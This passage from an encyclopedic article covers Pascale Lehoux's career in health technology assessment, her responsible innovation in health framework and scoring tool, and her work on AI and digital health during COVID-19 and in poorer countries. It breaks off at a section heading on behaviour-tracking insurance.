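# Pascale Lehoux: career and work on responsible innovation in health

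## From industrial design to the study of health technology, up to 2015

Pascale Lehoux is a Québec researcher who studies health technology and health policy. She teaches at the Université de Montréal, where she is a full professor in the department that covers health management, evaluation and policy. Since August 2023, she has also been scientific vice-president of INESSS (Institut national d'excellence en santé et en services sociaux), the Québec public body that evaluates drugs, technologies and practices in health and social services. She is best known for her work on responsible innovation in health (RIH), an approach to judging how well new health technologies serve health systems and society. She and her colleagues developed RIH in a research programme named In Fieri. ISPOR, an international society for health economics and outcomes research, credits her with two books and more than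 170 peer-reviewed articles.

### Training and appointment

Lehoux took a bachelor's degree in industrial design at the Université de Montréal and then a master's in planning, as HEC Montréal (2024) noted when it gave her its Gérard Parizeau Award. She completed a PhD in public health at the same university in 1996. According to the Canadian Academy of Health Sciences (CAHS), she did her postdoctoral training at the University of Amsterdam, in science and technology dynamics, and at the Conseil d'évaluation des technologies de la santé du Québec (CÉTS), the province's council for health technology assessment.

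In 1998 Lehoux joined the Université de Montréal's Department of Health Administration, where she has held her academic post ever since. The department has been renamed and now has "management, evaluation and policy" in its title. It has belonged to the university's School of Public Health since the school was created, which a government release on Newswire.ca, *Le gouvernement du Québec se joint à l'Université de Montréal*, dates to June 2013. From 2005 to 2015 she held the federally funded Canada Research Chair in Health Innovations. Most of the work described below comes from those ten years or the few before them.

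### What an assessment leaves out

Health technology assessment (HTA) evaluates drugs, devices, tests and other interventions to advise on whether and how a health system should use them. *Evaluating genetic and genomic tests for heritable conditions in Australia* lists what an assessment typically considers: the health problem and its current treatment, the technical features of the product, safety, clinical effectiveness, an economic evaluation, and ethical, organisational, social and legal aspects. In practice, assessments have usually focused mostly on safety, effectiveness and cost.

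Lehoux and Stuart Blume of the University of Amsterdam examined that gap between programme and practice in an early paper, *Technology assessment and the sociopolitics of health technologies* (2000), which compared HTA's stated aims with what assessors typically do. Their first case was the use in children of cochlear implants, electronic devices that give some deaf people a sense of sound. The case suited the comparison because many deaf people objected to implanting children on the ground that deafness is a way of life with its own language, and a trial that measures hearing cannot capture that objection. They used a second case, the remote monitoring of elderly people at home, to show how assessors might gather other kinds of evidence and run the process differently. Blume later offered a historical explanation for the gap in *Assessing health technologies in a changing world* (2009),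 arguing that HTA narrowed at the end of the 1970s in response to the institutions and politics around it, and that bioethics narrowed in parallel.

What would a wider assessment ask? The blog Hinnovic carried Lehoux's own adaptation of the framework, *How to identify the social and political implications of health innovations* (2007), which sorts the questions under four heads:

- **Actors:** which groups promote the technology, use it or live with its effects, and what does it mean to each?
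- **Resources:** who benefits, who pays, who accepts the risks and who answers for safety?
- **Power:** whose autonomy grows or shrinks, and who is in a position of authority?
- **Knowledge:** what do we know, whose knowledge is it, and how would more of it change people's positions?

These are a sociologist's questions. A designer also asks why the technology has the form it has. An assessor normally receives a finished product and asks whether it works, whereas a designer knows that somebody chose its functions and presumed user, and could have chosen otherwise. Researchers in the field still raise this point. *Understanding the Normativity of Health Technology Assessment* (2024) observes that a redesign could change a technology's effect, so a test of the existing version may measure an outcome that some of those concerned do not want.

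In 2003, Johri and Lehoux applied the framework to intensive care for very small newborns, where the cost per survivor does not settle the disputes over treatment. The Hinnovic adaptation summarises this case. A Californian study had put the average cost of treatment at $93,800 for each baby under 1,500 grams who survived the first year, and at $273,900 for those under 750 grams. Such figures can be used to argue for a cut-off by birth weight. Critics replied that a cut-off would save intensive care units little and would deny care to many babies who would otherwise live. Physicians feel a duty to rescue newborns whatever their long-term prospects, and in a US survey they often reported pressure to over-treat because of federal regulations and fear of legal action. In an open letter, a group of parents complained that they were given little information about likely outcomes and were threatened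 when they questioned treatment.

The framework gives an assessment body questions to consider but no rule for weighing the answers against one another or against a price. A committee with a deadline could fairly object that it has more to discuss and no way to reach a decision.

### High-tech care at home

Lehoux asked patients the same questions in her studies of home care. Governments were moving treatment out of hospitals, expecting this to be cheaper and more pleasant. In a survey she published in 2002 with Charland, Pineault, Richard and Saint-Arnaud, 98% of Québec's primary care organisations were using programmable pumps to deliver intravenous antibiotics at home and 84% were providing home oxygen. Lay people were now operating medical equipment, and nobody knew much about how they managed.

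*Patients' perspectives on high-tech home care* (Lehoux, 2004) covers four treatments: intravenous antibiotics, oxygen therapy, parenteral nutrition (liquid food pumped through a catheter into the bloodstream) and peritoneal dialysis, in which patients run fluid into and out of the abdominal cavity to clear waste from the blood. Lehoux and her team interviewed 16 patients and 6 carers, for one to two hours each, and watched nurses visit 16 other patients, all within 100 kilometres of Montreal. She divided user-friendliness into acceptance, or how favourable people are to using the device, and competence, or the abilities they need to use it effectively.

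Patients rarely found any of the four treatments (antibiotics, parenteral nutrition, dialysis and oxygen therapy) user-friendly. Oxygen therapy requires little skill, but acceptance of it was very low, especially in public, because people did not like others to see the tubes in their nose. Patients on parenteral nutrition and dialysis tended to become competent, although these treatments require a great deal of skill. Lehoux attributes this to their having little choice, since the alternatives were the hospital or death. Patients on antibiotics, who knew the treatment would end, stayed passive. One said, "You're always a slave to it."

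Some of the problems came from the design of the devices. Pump alarms went off when a tube merely twisted, and one woman slept badly because she feared her catheter would come loose. Some patients could not read the digital screen because of poor eyesight, weak English or illiteracy, so they worked from memory or guessed. The worst constraints appeared outside the home. A fixed oxygen concentrator could keep a person at home for up to 18 hours a day, and portable cylinders lasted only two to four hours. Relatives of people who could no longer eat invited them over less often. Few patients below retirement age had a full-time job, and disability pensions made matters worse by treating people as either able or unable to work, when their condition varied from day to day. The devices also had benefits. One man chose a machine that performed dialysis overnight because he would have lost his job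 if he had gone to hospital for three sessions a week.

Sixteen interviews across four treatments is about four patients per treatment, which is weak evidence for differences between treatments. Lehoux acknowledged that she could not examine the effect of gender, age or ethnicity with this design. She also argued that the interviews had begun to repeat themselves, which qualitative researchers usually take as a sign that they have found the main themes. The study cannot show how common each problem was, or whether patients would have fared better in hospital. A 2018 review, *The use of advanced medical technologies at home*, supports her general finding. The 22 articles it found on the psychosocial effects of such equipment report more independence and better quality of life for patients in general, but dependence on others, a restricted social life and a sense of stigma for some.

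A companion paper of 2004, with Saint-Arnaud and Richard, compared the manuals for the same four technologies with users' experiences. According to Hinnovic's *Patient manuals* (2008), the manuals show healthy, serene and sociable users, are written as if all patients had similar abilities, and present the procedure as a series of orderly steps. In fact, patients had to connect tiny tubes, disinfect surfaces, tell bottles of fluid apart, interpret alarms and set flow rates, often while ill or ageing. One woman who could not read ran her feeding pump from memory, with the help of a nurse's taped instructions and a colour-coded diagram. Another sweated and shook for up to 15 minutes before each treatment. These are extreme cases, and some patients coped without difficulty, but they are still evidence against writing a manual for only one kind of reader. The paper made the modest recommendation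 that manufacturers and hospitals describe the hard parts honestly.

The research also reached the people who run services. *Health Care Technology at Home* (Lehoux and Law, 2004) is a report on how Québec organised and delivered technology-based home care, written for AETMIS, then the province's HTA agency.

### *The Problem of Health Technology*

Routledge published Lehoux's first book, *The Problem of Health Technology*, in 2006. In it, she argues that the debate over health technology should centre on social and political questions rather than affordability. The book connects HTA with science and technology studies, the social science of how technologies emerge and become established. It starts with the promises and pitfalls of HTA, then examines what technologies do and what humans want "and for whom", and ends with an alternative framework and a chapter on better innovations.

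This claim goes further than her proposal with Blume six years before, which was to add social and political dimensions to assessments. It makes those dimensions central. There is a case for this, because asking whether a health system can afford a device assumes that the device is worth having in its present form and for the people it currently suits. Effectiveness is not purely medical either. Hinnovic, citing the book, points out that providers and patients do not use medical technology consistently, so clinical results vary with habits, beliefs, organisation and money. The obvious objection is that a public system has a fixed budget, so somebody must still decide what to leave out, even if social analysis can improve that decision.

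Andrew Webster, a sociologist of health technology, wrote in an endorsement of the book that HTA could become more transparent, and so more useful to policy, by recognising the norms within it. Renaldo Battista also called the book brilliant, but he was director of health administration at Lehoux's university and so not a fully independent judge.

### Citizens in deliberation

If the desirability of a technology is a political question, experts should not answer it alone. After the book, Lehoux studied what happens when members of the public take part. In *The unbearable lightness of citizens within public deliberation processes*, Lehoux, Daudelin and Abelson (2012) drew on four years of ethnographic observation of a Canadian genetics network that included citizens alongside scientists and policy people. They wrote biographical sketches of four of these citizens. Each citizen could contribute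 more or less depending on their values and interests, their lived experience, and whether the other members acknowledged them as participants.

They concluded from this that the search for the "ordinary" citizen is misleading. Organisers of public panels often want someone with no stake and no special knowledge, but the four sketches suggest that people take part by drawing on the very characteristics that would disqualify them as ordinary. Four people in one network are too few to establish this as a rule. Martin wrote a commentary on the essay, and the three replied in *A response to Martin on the role of citizens, publics and others* (2012). If nobody is ordinary, organisers have to decide which experience they want on a panel and defend the choice.

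The last project of the period involved the public much earlier, before there was any product to assess. In its protocol, *Examining the ethical and social issues of health technology design*, Lehoux, Gauthier and colleagues (2014) observed that designers make ethical and social assumptions on everybody's behalf and that few tools exist for checking them in advance. The team adapted a Dutch method that uses stories about the future. They made three video clips and six short stories, set within the next 25 years, about enhancement technologies for teenagers, preventive treatment for adults at genetic risk, and ageing in a high-tech world. Forty members of the public were to discuss the material in four workshops and then join 25 others in an online forum. The researchers planned to combine evidence from observation, the discussions and a survey of participants.

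Two ideas distinguish the protocol from an ordinary consultation. The first is that who counts as an expert depends on the topic. A patient may be the expert on a dialysis machine and a radiology technician the novice. Lehoux and colleagues also argue that experts and the public both reason from knowledge and values together, and they reject the common view that science supplies hard facts to which the public then adds soft preferences. The second idea is that morality changes along with technology. Their example is prenatal screening, which could become a viable innovation only after abortion had gained social and moral legitimacy. A scenario set 25 years ahead therefore has to include changes in values as well as in technology.

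A difficulty with this method is that the researchers write the stories, and through them influence what participants worry about. A committee with members from family medicine, nursing, engineering, genetics and other fields gave some protection by commenting on the drafts, but a panel of specialists is an odd check on a method meant to get beyond specialists' assumptions. *Assessment of a multimedia-based prospective method to support public deliberations* (Lehoux, Jimenez-Pernett and colleagues, 2016) reports how participants in the four Montreal workshops and the forum appraised the method. Their appraisal is a fair test of whether it works as a discussion, but finding out whether it would change what anybody designs would require following the designers.

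Lehoux wrote the 2014 protocol with researchers from several fields. Philippe Gauthier came from the Université de Montréal's School of Industrial Design, where she had begun, Bryn Williams-Jones from the university's Department of Social and Preventive Medicine, and Myriam Hivon and Patrick Vachon from its public health research institute. Fiona Miller worked on health policy in Toronto, and Jennifer Fishman on biomedical ethics at McGill.

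## The In Fieri programme: defining and measuring responsible innovation in health

The 2014 protocol was meant to bring public values into design before a product existed. In Europe, scholars and policymakers were pursuing the same aim under the name of responsible research and innovation (RRI), which seeks to align research and innovation with society's values by involving those affected early. The European Union built RRI into Horizon 2020, its research funding programme for 2014 to 2020. RRI grew out of technology assessment and the 1990s research programmes on the ethical, legal and social issues of genetics (Silva, Lehoux and colleagues, 2018, *Introducing responsible innovation in health*).

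In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out four principles for RRI. Innovators should think ahead about risks and opportunities (anticipation), examine the values behind their work (reflexivity), share choices with the people concerned (inclusion) and change course when something unforeseen happens (responsiveness). Demers-Payette, Lehoux and Daudelin applied these principles to medicine in a 2016 article in the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, "Responsible research and innovation: a productive model for the future of medical innovation". Lehoux, Roncarolo and colleagues (2018) summarise its argument in *What Health System Challenges Should Responsible Innovation in Health Address?* Developers should study the settings where people will use a product, involve professional users, lay users and the public in developing it, and adapt as knowledge and regulation change.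 They should also reconcile the values of the business sector, which makes the product, with those of the health sector, which uses it.

RRI scholars had neglected that commercial side. Of the 536 people counted in one mapping of the field at the end of 2014, only about a tenth worked in business.

### The programme and its people

In Fieri (Latin for "in the making") was Lehoux's seven-year programme on responsible innovation in health (RIH). The Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the federal funding agency, paid for it through the first competition of its Foundation Scheme, in which it ranked 22nd of the 150 programmes funded, according to the Canadian Academy of Health Sciences (2024). The Academy's biography of Lehoux gives the programme's length but not its dates. It probably ran from the mid-2010s to the early 2020s, since the team was consulting outside experts in Montreal by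 October 2016 and published its book in 2022.

Lehoux led the programme. Hudson Silva was first author of the main papers on the framework and the assessment tool, and Lysanne Rivard studied how innovators think about responsibility. Federico Roncarolo worked on the needs of health systems, and Robson Rocha de Oliveira and Andrée-Anne Lefebvre tested the tool. The team also included Geneviève Daudelin, who co-wrote the 2016 article, and Patrick Vachon, who worked on the 2014 protocol. Fiona Miller and Philippe Gauthier, who had also worked on that protocol with Lehoux, advised the team as outside experts, as did Jean-Louis Denis and Nicola Hagemeister.

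From 2015 to 2018 Lehoux also held the Université de Montréal Chair on Responsible Innovation in Health, which began in the year her federal Canada Research Chair ended. The Academy's biography lists only the federal chair. It also lists two awards from the In Fieri period: the 30th Anniversary Medal of the Canadian Agency for Drugs and Technologies in Health (2019), for contributions to HTA, and the University of Toronto's Peggy Leatt Award (2021), for research on improving health services.

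### What makes a health innovation responsible

In their 2018 framework paper, Silva, Lehoux, Miller and Denis define RIH as a "collaborative endeavour" in which stakeholders commit to specifying a set of ethical, social, economic and environmental requirements and meeting them at every stage, from design and financing to disposal. The resulting solution to the needs of health systems must be sustainable. The paper calls this solution "sociotechnical" because even a scalpel works only in combination with people and other equipment.

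RRI scholars disagree over whether to judge the product or the process of making it. Silva and colleagues judge both, as well as the organisation that brings the product to market. They first exclude any innovation that has not been shown to be safe and effective, or whose company behaves irresponsibly. They judge the rest on nine dimensions in five value domains. The table gives the two ends of each dimension's scale, as the team later set them for its assessment tool.

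| Value domain | Dimension | Least responsible | Most responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population health | Health relevance | Need is in the bottom quarter of the region's causes of ill health | Need is in the top quarter |
| Population health | Ethical, legal and social issues | No means of mitigating the issues that apply | Means of mitigating nearly all of them |
| Population health | Health inequalities | Widens avoidable differences in health | Narrows them |
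| Health system | Inclusiveness | Developers involved no stakeholders | Developers involved a diverse, relevant group by a formal method and explained how they used its input |
| Health system | Responsiveness | Addresses no particular challenge of the health system | Addresses one that the evidence marks as highly important in the region |
| Health system | Level and intensity of care | Requires the most specialised providers | Works in the hands of a patient, a family carer or a provider outside the clinic |
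| Economic | Frugality | Has none of three traits: affordability, a focus on core functions and ease of use, and optimised performance | Has all three |
| Organisational | Business model | Has none of five features, such as a social mission, free use of the innovation or prices that vary with ability to pay | Has three or more |
| Environmental | Eco-responsibility | Limits harm at no key stage of the product's life | Limits harm at three or more stages, from raw materials to disposal |

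Several of these dimensions reverse the usual incentives of the device industry. Under "level of care", a simple product that a family doctor can use is preferred to a sophisticated one that requires patients to go to a city hospital. Under "business model", the paper's example is the Aravind Eye Hospital in southern India, which provides a large share of its eye care to people on low incomes and remains economically viable.

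The team drew on real cases as well as theory. It searched social media, directories and websites for promising examples and compiled an inventory of 105, according to Silva and Lehoux's conference poster *Advancing health equity and sustainability*. One was a hand-powered nebuliser, which turns liquid medicine into a mist for the lungs. It performs as well as an electric model and was projected to sell for less than half the price. It is most valuable where lung disease is common and electricity is scarce, which is why the framework assesses responsibility in relation to where an innovation is used.

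The dimensions can conflict. Silva and colleagues wrote in 2018 that work on rare diseases may be responsible because companies neglect small markets, yet the health relevance scale is based on the size of the disease burden, so a treatment for a rare disease would tend to score badly. They also accepted a criticism of RRI by the philosophers Vincent Blok and Pieter Lemmens, that stakeholders differ in power and information and so cannot simply become responsive to one another. They said they included the business model partly for this reason. Including it makes commercial interests visible to an assessor but does not give participating patients more power.

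### The RIH Tool

The RIH Tool uses the framework to score innovations. Silva, Lefebvre and colleagues described it in *Fostering Responsible Innovation in Health*, published online in March 2020, and Lehoux and colleagues later adapted it to digital tools with and without artificial intelligence. An assessment has three steps.

Screening consists of four yes-or-no questions: whether the innovation addresses a determinant of health, whether it is new in some way, whether it is unavailable where its intended users live, and whether its maker has harmed people, animals or the environment. A disqualifying answer to any of them ends the assessment.

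In the assessment step, at least two researchers rate the innovation on the nine attributes (the tool's term for the dimensions) and settle disagreements by discussion. An A is worth 5 points, a B 4, a C 2 and a D 1, so raters cannot choose a middle score of 3.

The overall score from the rating step is the mean of the scores for the attributes on which the raters found information. A score of 4.1 or more means that almost all features of responsibility are present, 3.1 to 4.0 many, 2.1 to 3.0 few, and 2.0 or less almost none. The raters also grade their evidence, giving 1 point to the maker's own documents, 2 to reports by governments and independent bodies, and 3 to peer-reviewed research. The score counts only if the raters found information on at least seven of the nine attributes and their evidence averages at least 2 points.

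One published example is a menstrual cup that a company gives away in developing countries for each one it sells elsewhere. It scored 5 for health inequalities, responsiveness, level of care, frugality and eco-responsibility, and 4 for each of the other four attributes. Its 41 points over nine attributes average 4.6. An implantable defibrillator, which shocks a dangerously irregular heart back into rhythm, scored 5 for health relevance, 4 for responsiveness, and 1 or 2 for each of the other five attributes scored. The raters found no information on its frugality or its effect on inequalities, so its 16 points were averaged over seven attributes, giving 2.3.

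Clinical benefit counts only as a threshold at the screening step, so the score of 2.3 does not show whether cardiologists should implant the device. The team also says that a lack of signs of responsibility does not make an innovation "irresponsible". All nine attributes have equal weight because the team found no good argument in the literature for ranking them. But the population health and health system domains have three attributes each and the environment has only one, so a product that went from the worst environmental rating to the best would gain less than half a point overall.

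### How well the tool holds up

The team first asked international experts to assess its criteria in a two-round Delphi study, in which experts comment on proposals and then reconsider them after seeing the group's answers. RRI scholars, biomedical engineers, bioethicists and HTA specialists sent more than 300 comments and agreed on most of the criteria. In early 2019, two members of the team independently applied the tool to 25 innovations. They agreed completely on the screening questions, and their agreement on the overall score, corrected for chance, was 0.919, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest on health inequalities (0.630) and inclusiveness (0.741), which require the most judgement.

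These figures are good, but they were obtained under easy conditions. Both raters were co-authors who knew the framework well, and they scored from a shared spreadsheet of evidence, so the test does not show whether two teams gathering evidence independently would arrive at the same score. The authors acknowledge the raters' familiarity with the framework and want trials with outsiders. Agreement between raters measures only consistency, and the study did not examine whether high-scoring innovations go on to do more for health systems.

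Poor evidence was a bigger problem. The raters could document enough attributes for 22 of the 25 innovations, but the sources were good enough for only nine. Under the tool's rules, at least 16 of the 25 scores should therefore not inform a decision. Information on environmental impact existed for only 11 innovations. Where there was information, most innovations did well on health relevance and responsiveness but poorly on inclusiveness, eco-responsibility and the handling of ethical issues. Because the team had mostly picked innovations that already looked responsible, the weaknesses are more informative than the strengths.

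Another difficulty is that the tool requires a product that is ready for use and has some evidence of safety and effectiveness, whereas Lehoux and her colleagues want to influence innovations early, while their makers can still change them. Silva and colleagues answer that "early" means any time when an assessment could still change what the innovation will do, and that developers can use the nine attributes as a guide before a score is possible. This is reasonable, but it makes the tool a checklist at the stage where the programme most wanted influence.

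### What do health systems need?

To rate responsiveness, an assessor has to know what a health system lacks. To gather this knowledge, Lehoux and colleagues conducted a scoping review, which maps the research on a broad subject without grading the quality of each study. The *International Journal of Health Policy and Management* published it online in November 2018 and in print in 2019. The team searched eight databases for articles published since 2000, screened 4,820 abstracts and kept 254 articles on 99 countries. They extracted 1,391 challenges from these articles and sorted them by type and by the country's score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy.

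Three kinds of challenge made up more than two-thirds of the total: service delivery (25%), human resources (23%), and leadership and governance (21%). Human resources challenges were the most common in the least developed countries, and service delivery challenges were the most common in the most developed. Access to care was the most common service delivery problem overall. Infrastructure and supplies, the category that includes drugs and devices, made up only 8%. Within this category, poorer countries had problems with equipment and distribution, while rising costs and demand were more of a concern in richer countries.

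New technology can make a health system's larger problems worse. A device that only highly trained staff can operate adds to the shortage of such staff and stays in the cities. Lehoux and her colleagues therefore recommend giving priority to innovations that need little training, or training that local peers can provide. They also want health ministries to tell the officials who finance innovation about the system's needs, so that money goes to ventures that would meet them.

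The percentages measure how often researchers write about a problem, which is a poor guide to how much it matters. The paper acknowledges this and calls the absence of environmental challenges "intriguing", given the carbon footprint of health care. The United States also accounted for 48% of the material on the most developed countries.

### Six commentaries and a reply

The journal published six commentaries in 2019. Abrishami and Repping wrote the most favourable, *Nurturing Societal Values in and Through Health Innovations* (2019), endorsing the priorities and adding that everyone involved, not only policymakers, must commit to them. Lehoux and her co-authors answered all six in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Systems of Innovation and Health Systems* (2019).

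Two of the commentaries questioned the method. The review had sorted its challenges using a framework by Josefien van Olmen and others. In *The Need for a Dynamic Approach to Health System-Centered Innovations*, van Olmen, Marchal and colleagues (2019) objected that treating the components of a health system separately hides the interactions that cause its problems. For example, if a clinic gets a new tool for reporting disease outbreaks but has no reliable internet, the tool fails, and remote areas fall further behind. They also doubted that grouping countries by human development was the most useful choice, and questioned treating frequency as a sign of priority. Buttigieg (2019), in *Innovation Strategies and Health System Guiding Principles to Address Equity and Sustainability*, wanted more attention to the type of health system, since some are based on solidarity and universal coverage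 much more than others. The reply defends the human development index as a way to include poorer countries that fit badly into classifications made for rich ones, and welcomes van Olmen's proposal to map feedback between components. It does not address the objection about frequency.

Bernd Stahl, a scholar of RRI, questioned the idea of responsibility. In *Who is Responsible for Responsible Innovation?*, Stahl (2019) argued that whether software saves a health system money or costs it more depends on the setting, which no researcher or company controls. If the outcome depends on a network of people and institutions, perhaps nobody is responsible for it, and then it is unclear how the term "responsible innovation" is useful. He also found the review's aggregate data too abstract to guide practice.

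Lehoux and colleagues replied that Abrishami and Repping had found practical guidance in the same data. On responsibility, they cited their interviews with Canadian health innovators, who supported RIH and called for regulation to foster it, and a synthesis of earlier studies in which public policy had sheltered new kinds of innovation until they could survive without that support. They concluded that many stakeholders "feel responsible" for RIH. This does not answer Stahl's point, because people can feel responsible for a result that none of them can bring about or be held to account for. The evidence on sheltered markets is more relevant because it at least identifies a party, the government, that can change the setting.

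Alexander Peine, who studies ageing and technology, objected to treating health innovations and health systems as separate things, one of which has an "impact" on the other. In *The Co-Constitution of Health Systems and Innovation*, Peine (2019) argued that each shapes the other. Developers of technology for older people like to measure falls because falls are easier to measure than loneliness, and their products then help to define old people as people who fall. Needs and values change along with technology, so current needs are an unsafe guide to future innovation. Lehoux and her colleagues replied that they separate health systems from *systems of innovation* because the two sets of institutions developed under different policies with different goals, and that RIH aims to realign them. This clarification is fair, since a ministry of health and a venture capital fund do want different things.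 But it does not address changing values, even though Lehoux's own 2014 protocol had insisted that morality changes along with technology.

In *Innovation, Demand, and Responsibility*, Harro van Lente (2019) argued that demand is not "just there" to be mapped. In his example, Dutch hospitals competing for prestige bought the expensive Da Vinci surgical robot, patients assumed that new meant better, and some older surgeons liked that the robot hid their trembling hands. He also noted that in vitro fertilisation once seemed beyond the proper tasks of a health system, but many countries now regard it as a legitimate claim. Lehoux and her co-authors replied that an industry that follows users' wishes will keep producing machines like the robot, which is why somebody has to state what the system as a whole needs. To the objection that technology is hard to steer, they responded that today's devices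 are what innovation systems "were structured to generate" and health systems were willing to pay for, so different structures should yield different devices. Their reply is persuasive, provided they accept that a statement of system needs is also a political document, open to disputes that a count of published articles cannot settle.

### The book

The programme's findings reached practitioners in *Responsible Innovation in Health* by Lehoux, Rivard and Silva (2022), an open-access book from Palgrave Macmillan. It covers the concepts, then the methods for making and measuring responsible innovations, and finally the incubators, technology transfer offices and public policies that could support them. It also partly solves the timing problem of the RIH Tool with a "Responsible Design Compass" for innovators who have an idea but no product yet. Innovators place their project on a sliding scale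 for each value domain. They weigh serving the most common needs against filling gaps in care for people with rare diseases, reliance on end users against reliance on experts, frugality against the leading edge, profit against wider health benefits, and environmental impact against health requirements.

Mentallys, an app to help people navigate mental health services, is one of the book's cases. Stéphane Vial, a professor of design at the Université du Québec à Montréal, describes it in a box in the chapter on designing a solution. Its designers worked with patients, families, carers and clinicians. Their main ethical worry was privacy, since data about people seeking mental health care are sensitive and valuable to advertisers. The team planned to generate as little data as possible and to make any leaked data unusable, whereas many apps collect data even when nobody is using them. As Lehoux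 and colleagues present it, the case illustrates one attribute well, but it is the developer's own account of a project still under way and contains no results from users.

Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation devoted to responsible innovation, published *Responsible Innovation in Health. A book review* in 2022. The reviewer found the book easy to read and well researched, and thought the method would work in fields beyond health. The compass reminded the reviewer of the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven's "moral overload", in which an innovator faces more moral demands than anyone could satisfy at once. The review is independent of Lehoux's team, but the foundation shares the team's commitment to responsible innovation and was associated with a design course at Milan Polytechnic that already used the book.

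## Work on artificial intelligence and digital health

While the In Fieri team was building its tool for health innovations in general, Lehoux also became co-chair of research at OBVIA, the Québec-based international observatory on the societal impacts of artificial intelligence (AI) and digital technology. She held the role from 2018 to 2022, according to INESSS's *Pascale Lehoux*.

Québec's chief scientist launched OBVIA in December 2018. The Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding body, pays for it and Université Laval hosts it. By 2020 it had more than 200 researchers, mainly from nine universities and nine colleges, according to OBVIA's *Rapport annuel 2019-2020*. Responsible innovation is central to its research, and its ethical charter is the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for AI.

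Lehoux shared the research post with Philip Jackson, a professor of psychology at Laval. They ran scholarships for students and competitions for research funding. In the first competition, an international committee under their supervision chose three projects, each worth nearly $160,000 over three years. One team studied how recommendation algorithms could help readers find Québec literature, another studied the skills workers will need, and a third studied an AI tool for diagnosing tuberculosis. OBVIA has continued without her and received a further $15 million for 2023 to 2028, according to Université Laval's *Une deuxième phase pour l'OBVIA* (2024).

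Lehoux's publications on AI deal with software that predicts, classifies, recommends or monitors within health care. She and her co-authors worry about biased data, unequal access, who controls patients' data, who is responsible for mistakes, energy use and waste, and whether a product suits the way people give and receive care. The 2020 texts and the 2024 hospital study described here do not discuss AI that acts autonomously or the possibility of losing control of very capable systems, so her views on those subjects cannot be inferred from them. In 2024, OBVIA published a dialogue on the major risks of generative AI, which is listed in Université Laval's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, but Lehoux's term had ended by then and she is not among its authors.

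### The pandemic brief

In March 2020 OBVIA received a special grant to study the digital tools governments were deploying against COVID-19. One result was a policy brief, led by Lehoux, for public decision-makers and developers. It came out in French in May and in English in June. In *Can we innovate responsibly during a pandemic?*, Lehoux, Alami and colleagues (2020) argued that much of the future was predictable, although experts and journalists kept repeating that it was uncertain. Many of the tools on offer dated from before the pandemic, and the largest technology companies already made their money from data.

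They therefore wanted decision-makers to look at the companies as well as the products. This meant asking which firms had the expertise and money, to whom they answered, whether they had so far obeyed environmental, labour and privacy rules, and whether governments had managed to enforce those rules. Developers had to ask whether the health system could absorb their product, whether staff could deliver its benefits to all patients, and what biases lay in their data and models.

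The brief illustrates each of the four RRI principles with a case. The case for anticipation is remote care, which Québec had made much easier in March 2020 by lifting restrictions on matters such as payment. Lehoux and her co-authors ask whether people in every region can use it, whether patients and professionals want it, and how it will affect clinical practice in the long run.

Lehoux and colleagues illustrate reflexivity with an algorithm that predicts which COVID-19 patients will survive, to help decide who gets priority for intensive care. It might use age, gender, other illnesses, cognitive capacity and socioeconomic status. They object that none of these is purely clinical, because the effects of disadvantage build up over a lifetime. They want developers to state such biases openly and reduce them at the source. But if poorer patients do die more often, an accurate prediction will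 rank them lower, and correcting for that may mean saving fewer lives. The brief offers no method for deciding whether to make that correction.

Contact-tracing apps, which used Bluetooth to warn people who had been near an infected person, illustrate inclusion. Such an app has to take account of measures like plexiglass screens and handwashing, be clear to every citizen, protect privacy and disclose any commercial interests behind it. Governments should use it only if they have enough diagnostic tests in the right places. Lehoux and her colleagues also think that users may reasonably ask where and when they met the infected person. But to tell them where, the app would have to record people's locations, which a designer concerned with privacy would avoid.

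On responsiveness, they call for regulation that is more agile but no less strict. American officials had suspended penalties for remote-care providers who broke health privacy rules in good faith, and Lehoux and her co-authors warn in the brief that safeguards lifted in haste may be difficult to restore. They are also wary of 1 Day Sooner, an organisation that had recruited more than 28,000 volunteers for vaccine trials in which researchers would deliberately expose them to the virus. They think its campaign gave an incomplete picture of what slows innovation, and ask whether patents and poor coordination were also obstacles.

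The paper's practical advice is to combine remote hackathons and open platforms with focus groups and community radio, and to draft scenarios for others to critique. These steps take time. The paper considers the waste of scarce staff and money on the wrong tool, but it does not estimate the harm from waiting for a better one, which in the spring of 2020 could have included deaths.

### AI in poorer countries

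Hassane Alami, who co-wrote the brief, became a regular collaborator. He was then a postdoctoral fellow with In Fieri, on a scholarship that INESSS co-funded. He and Lehoux later wrote together about virtual care, hospitals' readiness for AI and the environmental sustainability of health systems. He led two more articles in the summer of 2020, with Lehoux as third of ten authors on one and fourth of eight on the other.

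In June 2020, Alami, Rivard and colleagues published *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article about low- and middle-income countries, in *Globalization and Health*. Africa, for example, has 25% of the world's burden of disease but 3% of its health workers. AI might help by screening patients where there are no specialists, translating for patients or predicting outbreaks, but Alami and colleagues found few sound local evaluations of whether it does. They say there are five "building blocks" for responsible adoption but name only four.

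One task is to train and keep local experts, despite fierce international competition for their skills. Developers mostly train medical AI on data from rich countries, so it may fail elsewhere. In the article's example, a system trained on records in which doctors had over-diagnosed schizophrenia in African Americans could misdiagnose people in sub-Saharan Africa. A software error can harm far more patients at once than a clinician's error. Officials, health workers and patients also need some basic training in AI, consent and privacy.

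The authors also want a monitoring system through which people can report faults and share repairs, perhaps run by international agencies. Without one, companies could treat products that regulators in rich countries would reject as good enough for the poor, and sell them. Of the ordinary medical devices donated to these countries, 70 to 90% fail or do not work as expected, often because they lack a fuse, a manual or a trained operator.

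A third requirement is to plan for the whole health system. Aid agencies tend to run separate programmes for malaria, HIV or maternal health, and if each brings its own AI, a fragile system may fragment further. A diagnosis is also of little use, and may bring stigma, if the patient cannot reach or afford treatment. Alami and his co-authors want evidence that AI offers a real benefit over alternatives without new technology, such as training health workers and persuading them to stay in remote areas.

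Finally, they call for local leadership that includes women, minorities and poor communities, because outsiders can misjudge what is safe. For example, a private diagnosis by smartphone could put a woman in danger where men control women's access to information and care, even though it seems to protect her from stigma.

These conditions are sensible, but nobody has costed them, and the countries that most need local experts are the least able to outbid foreign employers for them. The monitoring system would depend on large technology companies, and the article gives them no particular reason to cooperate. Still, the general approach has lasted. *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare*, a scoping review from April 2026, also recommends adapting AI to local data, designing it with the people concerned and building up local innovation. It recommends open-source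 software as well.

### Insurance that tracks behaviour

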